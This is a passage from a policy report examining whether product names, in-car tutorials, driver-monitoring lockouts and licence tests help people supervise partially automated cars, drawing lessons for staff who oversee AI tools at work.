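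Drivers who had ridden along for a demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite this study to support teaching drivers in the car, and drivers found the demonstration more useful than the video for learning to switch the system on. But the demonstration seems to have made them more relaxed. They kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for drivers who had watched the video.

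### Was it the name?

Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and presenter's manner together, much as an advertising campaign would, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the name. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator was energetic but hurried through the limitations in a flat voice, and the driver sat smiling with her hands behind her head. The researcher who demonstrated AutonoDrive raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for its reliability.

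After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but these figures don't establish it. The 42% of the AutonoDrive group who found the name misleading and the 56% who were wrong about vehicles alongside add up to 98%, so there might be nobody who was in both groups.

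A survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, comes closer to isolating the effect of the name. In 2018, the institute asked 2,005 drivers by telephone what they thought was safe to do while a Level 2 system was on (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers gave the systems' names but not the brands or any other information, according to The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019). The five names were Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist.

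According to Singer and Jenness's summary, drivers were more likely to consider various other activities safe with a system called Autopilot than with systems of other names. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* concludes that the name signals to drivers that they can look away and think about other things. Yet Autopilot at the time required the driver to move the steering wheel occasionally, while Super Cruise didn't.

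The survey measured opinions rather than driving behavior. Leaving out the word "Tesla" couldn't make people forget what they had heard about Autopilot, so some answers may reflect years of news and advertising. Ordinary technical terms can also mislead. In *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, drivers rated how 13 common terms divided the work between the person and the car, and in several cases their ratings did not match the technical definitions.

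### Can a better name help?

Descriptive names might help correct users' expectations if grand names inflate them. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) tested this idea at BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute. They showed 37 employees from outside the automotive engineering division short videos of the displays for seven driving systems. One group saw names such as "Assisted Mode" and "Automated Mode", and reminders such as "Please supervise and correct". The other saw names modelled on real products, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders.

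Everyone had first read BASt's explanation of what the driver must do at each stage of automation, but the groups still gave quite different answers.

| Correct answers about | Descriptive names and reminders (19 people) | Marketing-style names (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | 73% | 50% |
| Who does the driving | 68% | 53% |
| How the person may behave | 68% | 51% |
| Which other activities are allowed | 53% | 44% |

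All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The advantage was particularly large for a Level 2 system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Czupi and Shi suggest that people find it counterintuitive to remain responsible for driving while their hands are free.

The study has the same weakness as the American experiment, because the names and the reminders changed together. More than half of the people who saw the reminders said they had relied on them for their answers, so the reminders may explain most of the difference in answers. The marketing-style names were also in English, a foreign language for these participants. Nobody drove in the study, which the two researchers planned as a preliminary check before an experiment on the road.

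Descriptive names were also far from a complete remedy. Only six of the 19 people who saw them could rank the systems by level of automation, compared with none of the 18 in the other group. People given both a good name and an explicit reminder still got more than a quarter of the questions about their own role wrong. Owners of adaptive cruise control, which also has a fairly plain name, know little more about its limits than other drivers do.

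### Do experienced drivers learn past the name?

One might reply that product names matter only to beginners. Nobody expects a smartphone to be intelligent despite its name, and an owner who has corrected her car's steering many times should know what the system can do, whatever it is called.

A 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems, described by Singer and Jenness, supports this view. They gave 51 people either an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its problems, or one with invented problems. The participants then drove with the system in a simulator three times over six weeks. Their beliefs moved towards the truth, whichever description they had read. Those who had read the description that left out the problems lost trust with each drive and ended with the least trust. A carmaker that oversells its system may therefore eventually disappoint its customers.

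Singer and Jenness expected their own drivers to converge in a similar way, and the gap between the two groups did narrow. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group in all eight collision scenarios, and afterwards in only three. The gap narrowed because the more cautious DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight scenarios. The overconfident AutonoDrive group did not become more realistic, as its answers about collisions did not change significantly.

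A mistaken belief about sharp bends became much more common in the DriveAssist group during the drive. The system does not slow down for a bend when the driver has set too high a speed, but 27% of the group thought before the drive that it definitely or probably would. After half an hour of driving, 62% thought so.

The two experiments probably differ because drivers on the motorway rarely saw anything that could prove their beliefs wrong. The weather was dry, traffic was light and the car performed well, so they seem to have generalised from a pleasant drive. This explanation also fits the study by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers forgot limitations they never experienced. Its 15 participants drove the same route ten times over two months and learned most during the first five drives, or about three and a half hours.

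So experienced drivers can learn a system's limits despite its name if it fails often enough for them to notice. A name that overstates what the system can do does the most harm when failures are rare, because nothing in daily driving contradicts it. But half an hour on one road is weak evidence of what owners believe after years of use. A better test would follow buyers of the same system under two different names for at least a year.

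### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, took the view that names can mislead even when the small print is accurate. In November 2023 it filed accusations against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

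An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found against Tesla. According to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, the judge said the use of "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of ambiguity, and described "Full Self-Driving" as "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

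On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect, though press reports gave the period as 90 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

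Tesla complied and kept its licences. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026) reports that since 23 January, new Teslas in the United States and Canada have come with only basic adaptive cruise control as standard. Buyers who want the car to steer must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The case has removed one contested name, but the remaining name still suggests that the car drives itself, though "(Supervised)" qualifies this. Teoh's survey didn't include "Full Self-Driving", either alone or with "(Supervised)" added.

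Tesla is also challenging the decision in court and wants to use both original names again. It argues in a filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that everyone who bought or used the features saw "clear and repeated statements" that the car could not drive itself.

The experiment by Singer and Jenness partly supports Tesla's argument. Almost all of their AutonoDrive drivers understood that they had to supervise the car, so people can understand a clear statement of the basic rule even when the system's name exaggerates what it can do. But many of these drivers still believed the system would avoid collisions it couldn't avoid, even though they had received accurate information about its limits, so a true and widely understood disclaimer can fail to correct what people expect in an emergency.

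Tesla had said in December that no customer had come forward with a problem, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). This argument is weaker because a customer who believes what a name implies has no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

Some buyers have sued Tesla over its self-driving claims. On 16 October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed customers in California to bring their cases as class actions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court ruled on whether customers could sue as a group and did not decide whether Tesla had misled them.

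California acted after Tesla had used the names for years. UN Regulation 171, under which authorities in Europe and elsewhere approve such systems, instead includes in its approval rules a ban on describing a system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do. Authorities can apply this rule fairly easily to a false sentence in a brochure, but a name is harder to judge because it only hints at what the product does.

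### Who has to correct the advertising for an AI product?

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says about it, in promotional and sales material as well as in the instructions for use. If a brochure presents a tool as suitable for ranking job applicants, the provider can't easily rely on a line in the manual that calls it a general text assistant. The intended purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk.

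Article 4 makes the provider responsible for the AI literacy of its own staff, and the employer responsible for that of the staff who use the product. A recruitment agency may therefore have to correct an impression that someone else's advertising created. It can't withdraw the advertising, but it can collect the claims its recruiters have seen and go through each one in the course. Singer and Jenness's results suggest that telling recruiters to stay alert would not be enough. The agency would also have to tell them which errors the software won't catch, and repeat this after it has worked well for a few months.

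## Do in-car tutorials, consent screens and lockouts work better?

A carmaker can't send its customers on a course, but it can put instruction in the car and withhold a feature from drivers who skip the lesson or misuse the system. This withholding is called usage gating. The table compares four methods a carmaker might use.

| Device | What it tells the driver | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Consent screen, accepted once | The terms, if she reads them | Use by anyone who hasn't pressed "accept" |
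| Tutorial or quiz before first use | How the system works, where it fails and what she must do | Use by anyone who hasn't finished or passed, if the maker insists on it |
| Coaching while driving | What to do in the situation ahead | Nothing |
| Lockout after misuse | That she has gone too far | Further use, for the rest of the trip or longer |

Coaching only gives drivers information, while a lockout mainly restricts what they can do. Consent screens and compulsory tutorials do a little of both, but they no longer restrict drivers who have got past them.

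The best evidence is on lockouts and the reminders that come before them, which seem to shorten drivers' lapses. But drivers also learn how inattentive they can be before the car responds. In-car tutorials look like a good way to reach drivers, though there is little evidence yet that they improve how drivers supervise the system.

### Consent screens

Drivers can press "accept" without reading the text, so pressing it is very little proof that they have read it. The recruitment agency's attendance list would at least show that its recruiters had spent two hours in the room. A record of consent may still help a carmaker in court, which is a reason to keep the screen even if few people read it.

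The consent may also have little to do with safety. Before drivers first use BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, they must consent to sharing data with Ford, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Owners can later opt out of data sharing and keep using the system.

A short screen might do more good if it told drivers one important thing they didn't know. Above 65 mph, for example, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for stationary vehicles, and the owner's manual doesn't specifically say so. In the experiment by Merriman and colleagues, drivers made good use of a simple fact about glare, but they had just read it. An owner might need to remember such a fact a year after pressing "accept".

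### Lessons at the wheel

Drivers seem willing to take lessons in the car. For the AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), Greatbatch and colleagues recruited people to drive a 2023 Mustang Mach-E, presented as a new electric prototype, on a simple 107-mile route. The researchers asked participants to use the car's partial automation and made training available, but didn't tell anyone to take it.

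Half of the participants could watch a video on the car's screen while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages that the car offered at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat. More than 80% of those with the interactive training completed most or all of it, and the majority appeared to pay attention. When asked afterwards which training they had used, participants named the interactive version significantly more often than either of the other two.

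This is far better than the reach of manuals and dealers, but the comparison favors the training because participants knew they were in a study and had little else to do on a long, easy drive. Between 66% and 74% said they would use each type of training in a rental car. That would be valuable because renters are among the drivers who get the least explanation, but people often don't use things they say they would.

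Greatbatch and colleagues tested whether the training reached people, not whether it worked. They also had to keep the lesson from dangerously distracting drivers, so they chose a route with light traffic and started the messages on straight stretches where nobody was merging. A carmaker would need similar safeguards on every road where its customers drive.

An earlier study by Boelhouwer and colleagues had found no clear benefit from manual-style information. In *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (2020), they tested whether teaching in the car improves decisions. They gave 19 drivers an information brochure and another 19 a digital tutor that guided them during their first simulator session.

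The first session included fog, roadworks and a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Two later sessions without the tutor added hazards such as a broken-down car and an emergency vehicle running a red light. In every scene that required a takeover, the car would crash if the driver left the automation on. This makes the test more realistic than the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the systems kept working beyond their supposed limits.

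Drivers given the brochure relied on the automation incorrectly more often than drivers given the tutor. The estimated ratio was about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.02), so the true difference could be trivial or large. The groups did not differ significantly in correct or unnecessary takeovers.

The estimate also pools all three sessions, including the first, when the tutor was still guiding its drivers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the tutor's live guidance rather than from anything drivers learned. The tutor would still be useful in that case, but only while it was switched on. A tutor could warn drivers that buses sometimes hide pedestrians, but it couldn't point out a pedestrian that the car's sensors had missed.

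### How drivers adapt to reminders

Many Level 2 cars also use sensors to check whether the driver is holding the wheel or looking at the road. If she isn't, the car reminds her, and some cars eventually lock her out of the automation. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) recorded how 14 people responded to such a system during a month with a Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and all received about 90 minutes of training, including an hour on the road.

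At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for too long, the central screen silently showed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car sounded a tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while it slowed down. After that, the driver could not use Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

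| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers together | 9 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but not to avoid them. In the periods around the silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving was 9 points higher. When drivers let go of the wheel after a reminder, they did so about a second sooner than at the start. Their 90 minutes of training did not prevent these changes, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell how they would have behaved without it.

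IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if a system trains people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. Drivers adapt to other makers' systems too. With Volvo's Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

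Still, many short lapses may be safer than a few long ones. Reminders that escalated lasted about 13 seconds on average before the first tone or the lockout, and a car at 70 mph travels about 410 metres in that time. Mueller and colleagues treat the drop in these long episodes as evidence that reminders can encourage safer behaviour. They couldn't tell whether the drop outweighed the increase in short lapses, because they did not assess the overall consequences of the drivers' inattention.

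The sensor also measured attention poorly. In about half of the silent reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but presumably wasn't turning it. On 126 occasions, drivers used a knee or another part of the body to respond to a reminder. The silent reminder appeared on the central screen, so drivers looked at the road 56% of the time while it was showing, compared with 77% just before.

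### Do lockouts deter misuse?

Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Weekly lockouts fell steadily, from nine to four, two and one. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car and locking the driver out effectively deter excessive misuse. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without lockouts, and the decline may largely reflect one driver's change of habits.

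Drivers learn from a lockout only if they understand it. Three drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, despite an on-screen message that it was unavailable for the rest of the drive. Two of them did so at least once within about two seconds. The drivers may not have read the message, or may not have believed it.

Lockouts are also fairly common among regular users. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports an IIHS survey of 600 owners, in which about 40% of those with Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had switched off and refused to reactivate. Yet 42% of Autopilot owners and 53% of Super Cruise owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 12% of owners of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the lockouts, but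 a lockout feature evidently doesn't stop many owners from being comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States on 12 December 2023, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Its remedy was a software update that extended lockouts beyond a single trip. According to Teslarati, the update included eventual suspension from Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were taking responsibility.

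The recall followed a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The investigation identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing 20 crashes after the update and concerns from its own tests of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024).

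In one comparison with the camera obscured, NHTSA could not identify any difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). If this was the driver-facing camera, drivers could have avoided that part of the improvement by covering it.

The 20 crashes can't show that the update failed. To judge that, one would need to compare the number of similar crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update. A more serious problem is that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse. A safeguard that drivers can turn off has much the same weakness as instruction, because it mainly protects those who are already willing to be careful.

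By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few training programmes could reach such a large share of their audience. An employer's software supplier could similarly change a safeguard for every overseer overnight, so the effect would depend almost entirely on how good the safeguard was.

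### Two crashes with a camera watching the driver

A camera should be a stricter check on attention than a steering sensor because it tracks where the driver is looking. BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column. In the 2022 Mach-E, it alerts a driver who has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and the alerts become more urgent until the car brakes. But a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count.

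On 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph and killed its driver. The NTSB reconstructed where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds:

- central screen, 1.4 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- central screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds.

He had told the police he was following directions to a charging station, and those directions would have been on that screen. He looked at the road for one second out of five, in glances too short to recognise the danger, but the system classed him as attentive throughout. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

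Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and two people died. Its driver was impaired by alcohol. The system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen, but an image from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators held a phone there in a similar car, the system consistently recorded looking at the phone as looking at the road.

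The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash, nor in its earlier investigations of Level 2 systems. The manual didn't specifically state that adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, so the NTSB can't mean that the drivers knew every limit. But the San Antonio driver hardly saw the car he hit, so knowing this limit would have helped him only if it had kept his eyes on the road. The NTSB prefers systems designed to keep drivers engaged, citing the limited effectiveness of warnings and directives.

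It also calls for better monitoring, which is clearly possible. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, already expects this of cars that seek its top rating. They must warn drivers who look away for three seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any half minute, and the driver must look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. They must also detect a phone held high on the wheel.

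The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit. It is less certain that another warning would have helped, because he had looked away again after each of the two he received. Locking him out of BlueCruise after the second alert would have forced him to steer, but reading a map while steering is also unsafe.

Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report published by the television station KTVZ. That means the monitoring worked as Ford had designed it and still let both drivers stop paying attention.

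One of Ford's safeguards limits BlueCruise's hands-free mode to motorways that Ford has mapped and approved. This restriction works even if the driver isn't paying attention or doesn't know where the mode is suitable. The NTSB praises it, but it wouldn't have prevented these crashes, because both happened on approved roads.

### Annoyance and privacy

Stricter monitoring annoys people. The Tesla drivers received a reminder about every three miles on average. An earlier survey cited by Mueller and colleagues found that regular users considered reminders mildly annoying and lockouts much worse. A lockout has to be unpleasant to deter anyone. Drivers have a better reason to complain about false alarms, because a driver who gets reminders while her hand is on the wheel learns that they are often wrong, and she may turn the safeguard off if she can.

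Mueller and colleagues suggest making the reminders escalate sooner for drivers who keep losing attention. Ten of their 14 drivers never had a lockout and would presumably notice little difference. The idea is untested, and it would work only with a sensor that could tell attentive drivers from the others.

A camera that watches the driver's face also raises privacy concerns, though a car can monitor its driver without sending the images to anyone. The Mach-E's monitoring module analyses the images in the car and saves data only after certain events, such as a crash or sudden braking. Investigators needed those data to find out what had gone wrong, and the NTSB wants regulators to require more recording. Drivers might reasonably accept a camera that warns them but object if it also stores data that could be used against them.

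Privacy matters more at work, because an employee can't easily refuse monitoring that her employer has chosen. Employers could also easily choose a bad measure of attention. If a hospital's software won't let a radiologist approve a result until the scan has been open for 30 seconds, she can open it and answer an email, much as a driver can nudge the wheel with a knee. The hospital could instead slip in a few scans with known errors and suspend her right to approve results after she missed several. She could then pass only by finding the errors. This would also be less intrusive than filming her eyes, since the hospital would record only her answers.

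## Should knowledge of automation be part of a licence test?

In-car lessons and lockouts depend on what each carmaker decides to build. A government could instead put questions about automation in the driving test, which people must pass before they drive alone. The test would reach future renters and borrowers, who get almost no explanation of the cars they drive, and it wouldn't depend on a salesperson's patience or honesty. Unlike an attendance list, it would also measure what candidates know, and those who failed would have to study and retake it.

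A test would probably improve new drivers' knowledge of automation, but it would take decades to reach most drivers. Research on driver education also gives little reason to expect that better knowledge alone will prevent many crashes.

### What licensing authorities ask

*Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) makes automation a compulsory subject of the theory test. Member States must apply the rules from 26 November 2029. Candidates will have to know the advantages, limitations and risks of driver assistance and automated driving, how the systems differ, and what drivers must still do while a system is on. They will also have to know how the systems can affect a driver's awareness and behaviour, a requirement similar to the AI Act's clause on automation bias.

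In the road test, examiners must assess whether the candidate uses driver assistance properly, along with seat belts, mirrors and lights. But the test may be too short for them to see much of this. The minimum driving time for a car licence is 25 minutes, or about 12 miles at 30 mph. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 miles on average, the chance of it occurring during the test is about 1%. The directive doesn't expect examiners to stage hazards on public roads, but it lets authorities test reactions to them in a simulator, which could present every candidate with a lane line that the system misses.

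The Dutch licensing organisation includes driver assistance in its practical exam criteria, but examiners still need a standard method for assessing it. In Australia, Austroads' *New guideline helps driver licensing authorities test drivers* (2022) announced guidance for authorities whose candidates take the test in cars with these systems.

American guidance mostly keeps automation out of the road test. Under AAMVA's *Guidelines for Testing Drivers in Vehicles with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), written for licensing agencies, candidates may use "safety critical" systems, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, and shouldn't switch them off. They may not use "convenience" systems, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic parking, because the examiner is there to judge the driver's own skill.

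These rules are a sensible way to find out whether someone can drive. But Level 2 automation needs adaptive cruise control or something like it, so under these rules a candidate never shows the examiner that she can supervise a Level 2 car. Only the written test could check what she knows about it. AAMVA advises agencies to add the technology to their driver's manuals and says knowledge tests may need new questions. It also offers states a pool of more than 200 model questions covering everything a driver should know.

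Few American agencies seem to have gone far with this. The National Academies searched the web for what state transport agencies told the public about driver assistance in 2023 and 2024. They found some information from ten states, but only one had published enough to review. The search was quick and could have missed material. Driving schools may do better, since the national standards for teenage driver education, updated in 2023, include lessons on what the systems can and can't do.

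### Who would sit the test?

Adding a question on automation to the licence test would reach drivers slowly, because most of them have already passed. In Great Britain, roughly 900,000 people pass the practical car test each year and a little over 40 million hold a full licence, so new drivers make up about 2% of licence holders. At that rate, only about a fifth of licence holders would have faced the question ten years after it was introduced.

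The share among people who drive Level 2 cars would probably be even lower at first, because new drivers tend to have old cars. Someone who answers a question about lane centring at 18 may not own a car with it until she is 30. By then she may well have forgotten the answer, which may also have changed.

The EU directive states that all drivers must at all times have sufficient knowledge of how to use these systems, which in principle covers the more than 250 million people who already hold EU licences. But it lets Member States decide whether to act when drivers lack this knowledge, and it presents refresher courses as useful without requiring them. Car licences are normally valid for 15 years, and the renewal checks it describes cover health and eyesight.

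A government could add a short automation test at licence renewal. With a 15-year renewal cycle, about 7% of existing drivers would take it each year, in addition to new drivers, so nearly everyone would have taken it after 15 years. But millions of experienced drivers would risk losing their licences over a feature that many of them don't have. A compulsory lesson with a few questions at the end would be easier to defend, though it would be closer to a record of attendance than a test of knowledge.

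### What can a general test ask?

A national test has to be fair to candidates whatever car they go on to drive, so it can only cover facts that hold for all cars. Examiners can't usefully ask whether adaptive cruise control brakes for a stationary car at 70 mph, because the answer depends on the model. A software update may also change the answer for a single model. Tesla's recall changed its lockout rules this way, and a question about the old rules would have become wrong within weeks.

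Printed guidance also goes out of date. In 2019 AAMVA promised to update its testing guidelines every year, but in June 2026 its list of resources still showed the August 2019 edition.

The facts that don't change are mostly about the driver's role: drivers must watch the road, and the system may fail without warning. DeGuzman's simulator study suggests that these facts are more useful to teach anyway. But most people already know them or can guess them in an exam. Almost all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study knew the basic rule after training, yet many still expected too much of the car. An examiner can't use a question that nearly everyone gets right to predict who will be watching the road in five years.

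Harder questions could separate candidates better. An examiner might show a film of a car steering itself towards roadworks where the lane lines disappear, and ask the candidate to press a button when she would take over. But nobody yet knows which questions identify a good supervisor. The National Academies reviewed 44 studies of training in driver assistance and found no validated test of drivers' mental models. None of the studies tested how such training affects novice drivers, the people who take licence tests. Of 101 groups of participants, only eight had received no training, so the studies provide much better evidence of how courses compare than of what any course achieves.

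The National Academies also distinguish between efficacy (whether training works under ideal conditions) and effectiveness (whether it works in ordinary life). They conclude that research so far addresses only efficacy, and only in a preliminary way.

Scoring can also affect whether learners study automation. If a theory test has 50 questions, two of them about automation, and the pass mark is 43, a candidate can get both automation questions wrong and still pass. Learners who realise this may skip the chapter on automation. Authorities could avoid this by requiring a minimum score in each subject.

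### Does driver education prevent crashes?

No one has measured whether automation questions in a licence test reduce crashes. Researchers have tested driver education in general, with disappointing results.

The best-known experiment took place in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned more than 16,000 high-school students to one of three groups. The first took a course of about 70 hours, with work in simulators, on a practice range and on the road. The second took a much shorter course that covered little more than a learner needs for the licence test, and the third got no driver education at school. Students on the long course did better in tests of knowledge and skill. Those who got a licence also seemed to have slightly fewer crashes in their first months of driving, but this advantage soon disappeared.

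In 1986, Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the trial, counting everyone in each group whether or not they had a licence. Students assigned to the long course were more likely to get a licence than those assigned to no course, and also more likely to crash. The course put more teenagers on the road sooner, which could explain the extra crashes even if it made no one a worse driver.

Courses for people who already drive have done little better. A Cochrane systematic review of driver education after licensing (Ker and colleagues, first published in 2003) found 24 trials, most of them American and most about courses for drivers with poor records. In the pooled results of the 15 trials that reported crashes, trained drivers were 0.98 times as likely to crash as untrained ones (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), so the courses may have prevented up to about 4% of crashes, or none. Many of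 the trials were poorly conducted.

A 2% reduction would still be worth having if it were real and cheap, because across a whole country it could save more lives than a much stronger measure that reached only a few drivers. But these numbers are far below what people usually imagine when they call for better training.

Several things could explain why better scores didn't lead to clearly fewer crashes. A test shows what a driver can do when an examiner is watching, while many crashes depend on what she chooses to do later, such as driving tired or looking at her phone. The course's advantage may also shrink within months, as untrained drivers pick up much of the same skill through practice. And a course can make people more confident, so they take on situations they would otherwise have avoided.

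The second reason may apply less to automation. Drivers judge gaps in traffic every day but seldom meet a Level 2 system's rare faults, so a course could teach them something that practice wouldn't. A simple fact, like the one about glare in Merriman and colleagues' experiment, would suit a licence test well. The first reason seems to apply fully, because a theory question can't stop a driver from looking at a screen, as the San Antonio driver did.

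The companion guide to the National Academies' report, *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025), tells organisations that "reduce crashes" is too vague a goal for a training programme. It suggests asking how many learners used the materials, whether they knew more afterwards and whether they intended to change their behaviour. This is practical advice for a small agency that could never detect an effect on crashes. Still, the DeKalb course would have scored well on a measure of knowledge. A national licensing authority could do better by introducing the new questions region by region and using its crash records to compare the results.

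The directive doesn't specifically provide for such a comparison. The Commission must report on the directive's effects on road safety by November 2030, a year after the rules start to apply. The directive names some matters for that report, including changes to which vehicles a licence covers, but not the automation questions.

### Rules that limit exposure

Graduated licensing instead gives new drivers their full rights in stages. Early on, for instance, they may not drive late at night or carry several teenage passengers. Evaluations in North America, Australia and New Zealand have generally found fewer crashes among the youngest drivers after such schemes began. Most compare crash rates before and after a change in the law, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but their results are more consistent than those for driver education.

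Part of the reduction comes from young people driving less, which is how the rule works. This is a real hardship for a teenager with a night job. She has to obey the rule, but it doesn't require her to remember a lesson at the critical moment.

The same European Union directive does some of this. Under its accompanied-driving scheme, 17-year-olds may drive only with someone in the passenger seat who is at least 24 and has held a licence for more than five years. New drivers also face a probationary period of at least two years, with stricter rules on alcohol.

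The directive ties a licence to a particular technology. A person who passes the road test in an automatic car may generally drive only automatics. To remove the restriction, she must pass another test or complete at least seven hours of training in a manual car. A government could similarly allow drivers to use Level 2 automation only after a practical session with it. The police could hardly tell from outside whether a car was steering itself, so the car would have to check the driver's entitlement. The restriction could also make driving less safe, because some drivers would go without a system that might have helped them.

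### A certificate for people who oversee AI

A general certificate for AI overseers would have most of the same problems. It would show only what someone knew about AI systems in general on the day of the exam. A radiologist who earned it in 2027 might be using different software by 2029, or the same software after four updates. She would also have taken the exam fully alert and expecting trick questions, conditions very different from those of reading her two-hundredth scan of the week.

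The DeKalb result suggests another danger. Any harm the long course did came from getting more people onto the road. A certificate could similarly encourage an employer to hand oversight to junior staff, or to drop a second check because the first reader is now qualified. If the certificate improved each person's performance a little but the employer removed a safeguard that had been catching many errors, more errors would be missed overall.

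Employers have advantages over licensing authorities in testing knowledge of automation. A hospital knows which software each radiologist uses and when that software changes. It can test long-serving staff as easily as new ones, and it can repeat the test, as airlines do with their pilots. It can also ask about the errors that particular software makes, not just facts that apply to every tool on the market.

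The test would have to be long enough to distinguish better radiologists from weaker ones. Suppose the hospital gives each radiologist ten scans on which the software is wrong, and passes anyone who catches at least eight of the errors. A radiologist who catches 90% of such errors in the long run would pass 93% of the time, but one who catches 70% would still pass 38% of the time. With 40 scans and a pass mark of 32, the better radiologist would pass 98% of the time and the weaker one 11%. Reading 40 such scans in one sitting would be tiring, and radiologists would realise they were being tested, but the hospital could spread the scans over a year of ordinary work. It would then be measuring how radiologists perform on a normal day, which licence examiners don't get to see.

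## How much does training achieve for airline pilots?

Airlines train their pilots about as thoroughly as any employer could train the people who oversee its AI. They select pilots carefully, teach them one type of aircraft at a time, have them practise handling failures in simulators and retest them at regular intervals. Two pilots also watch the same instruments. If monitoring still goes wrong under these conditions, recruiters who have taken a two-hour course on AI are unlikely to monitor it much better.

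Experienced pilots still miss routine monitoring tasks in simulators, and teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. Training seems to help most when people experience an automation failure themselves rather than just being told that one may happen, but the benefit is largely limited to the kind of failure they experienced.

### What the rules require

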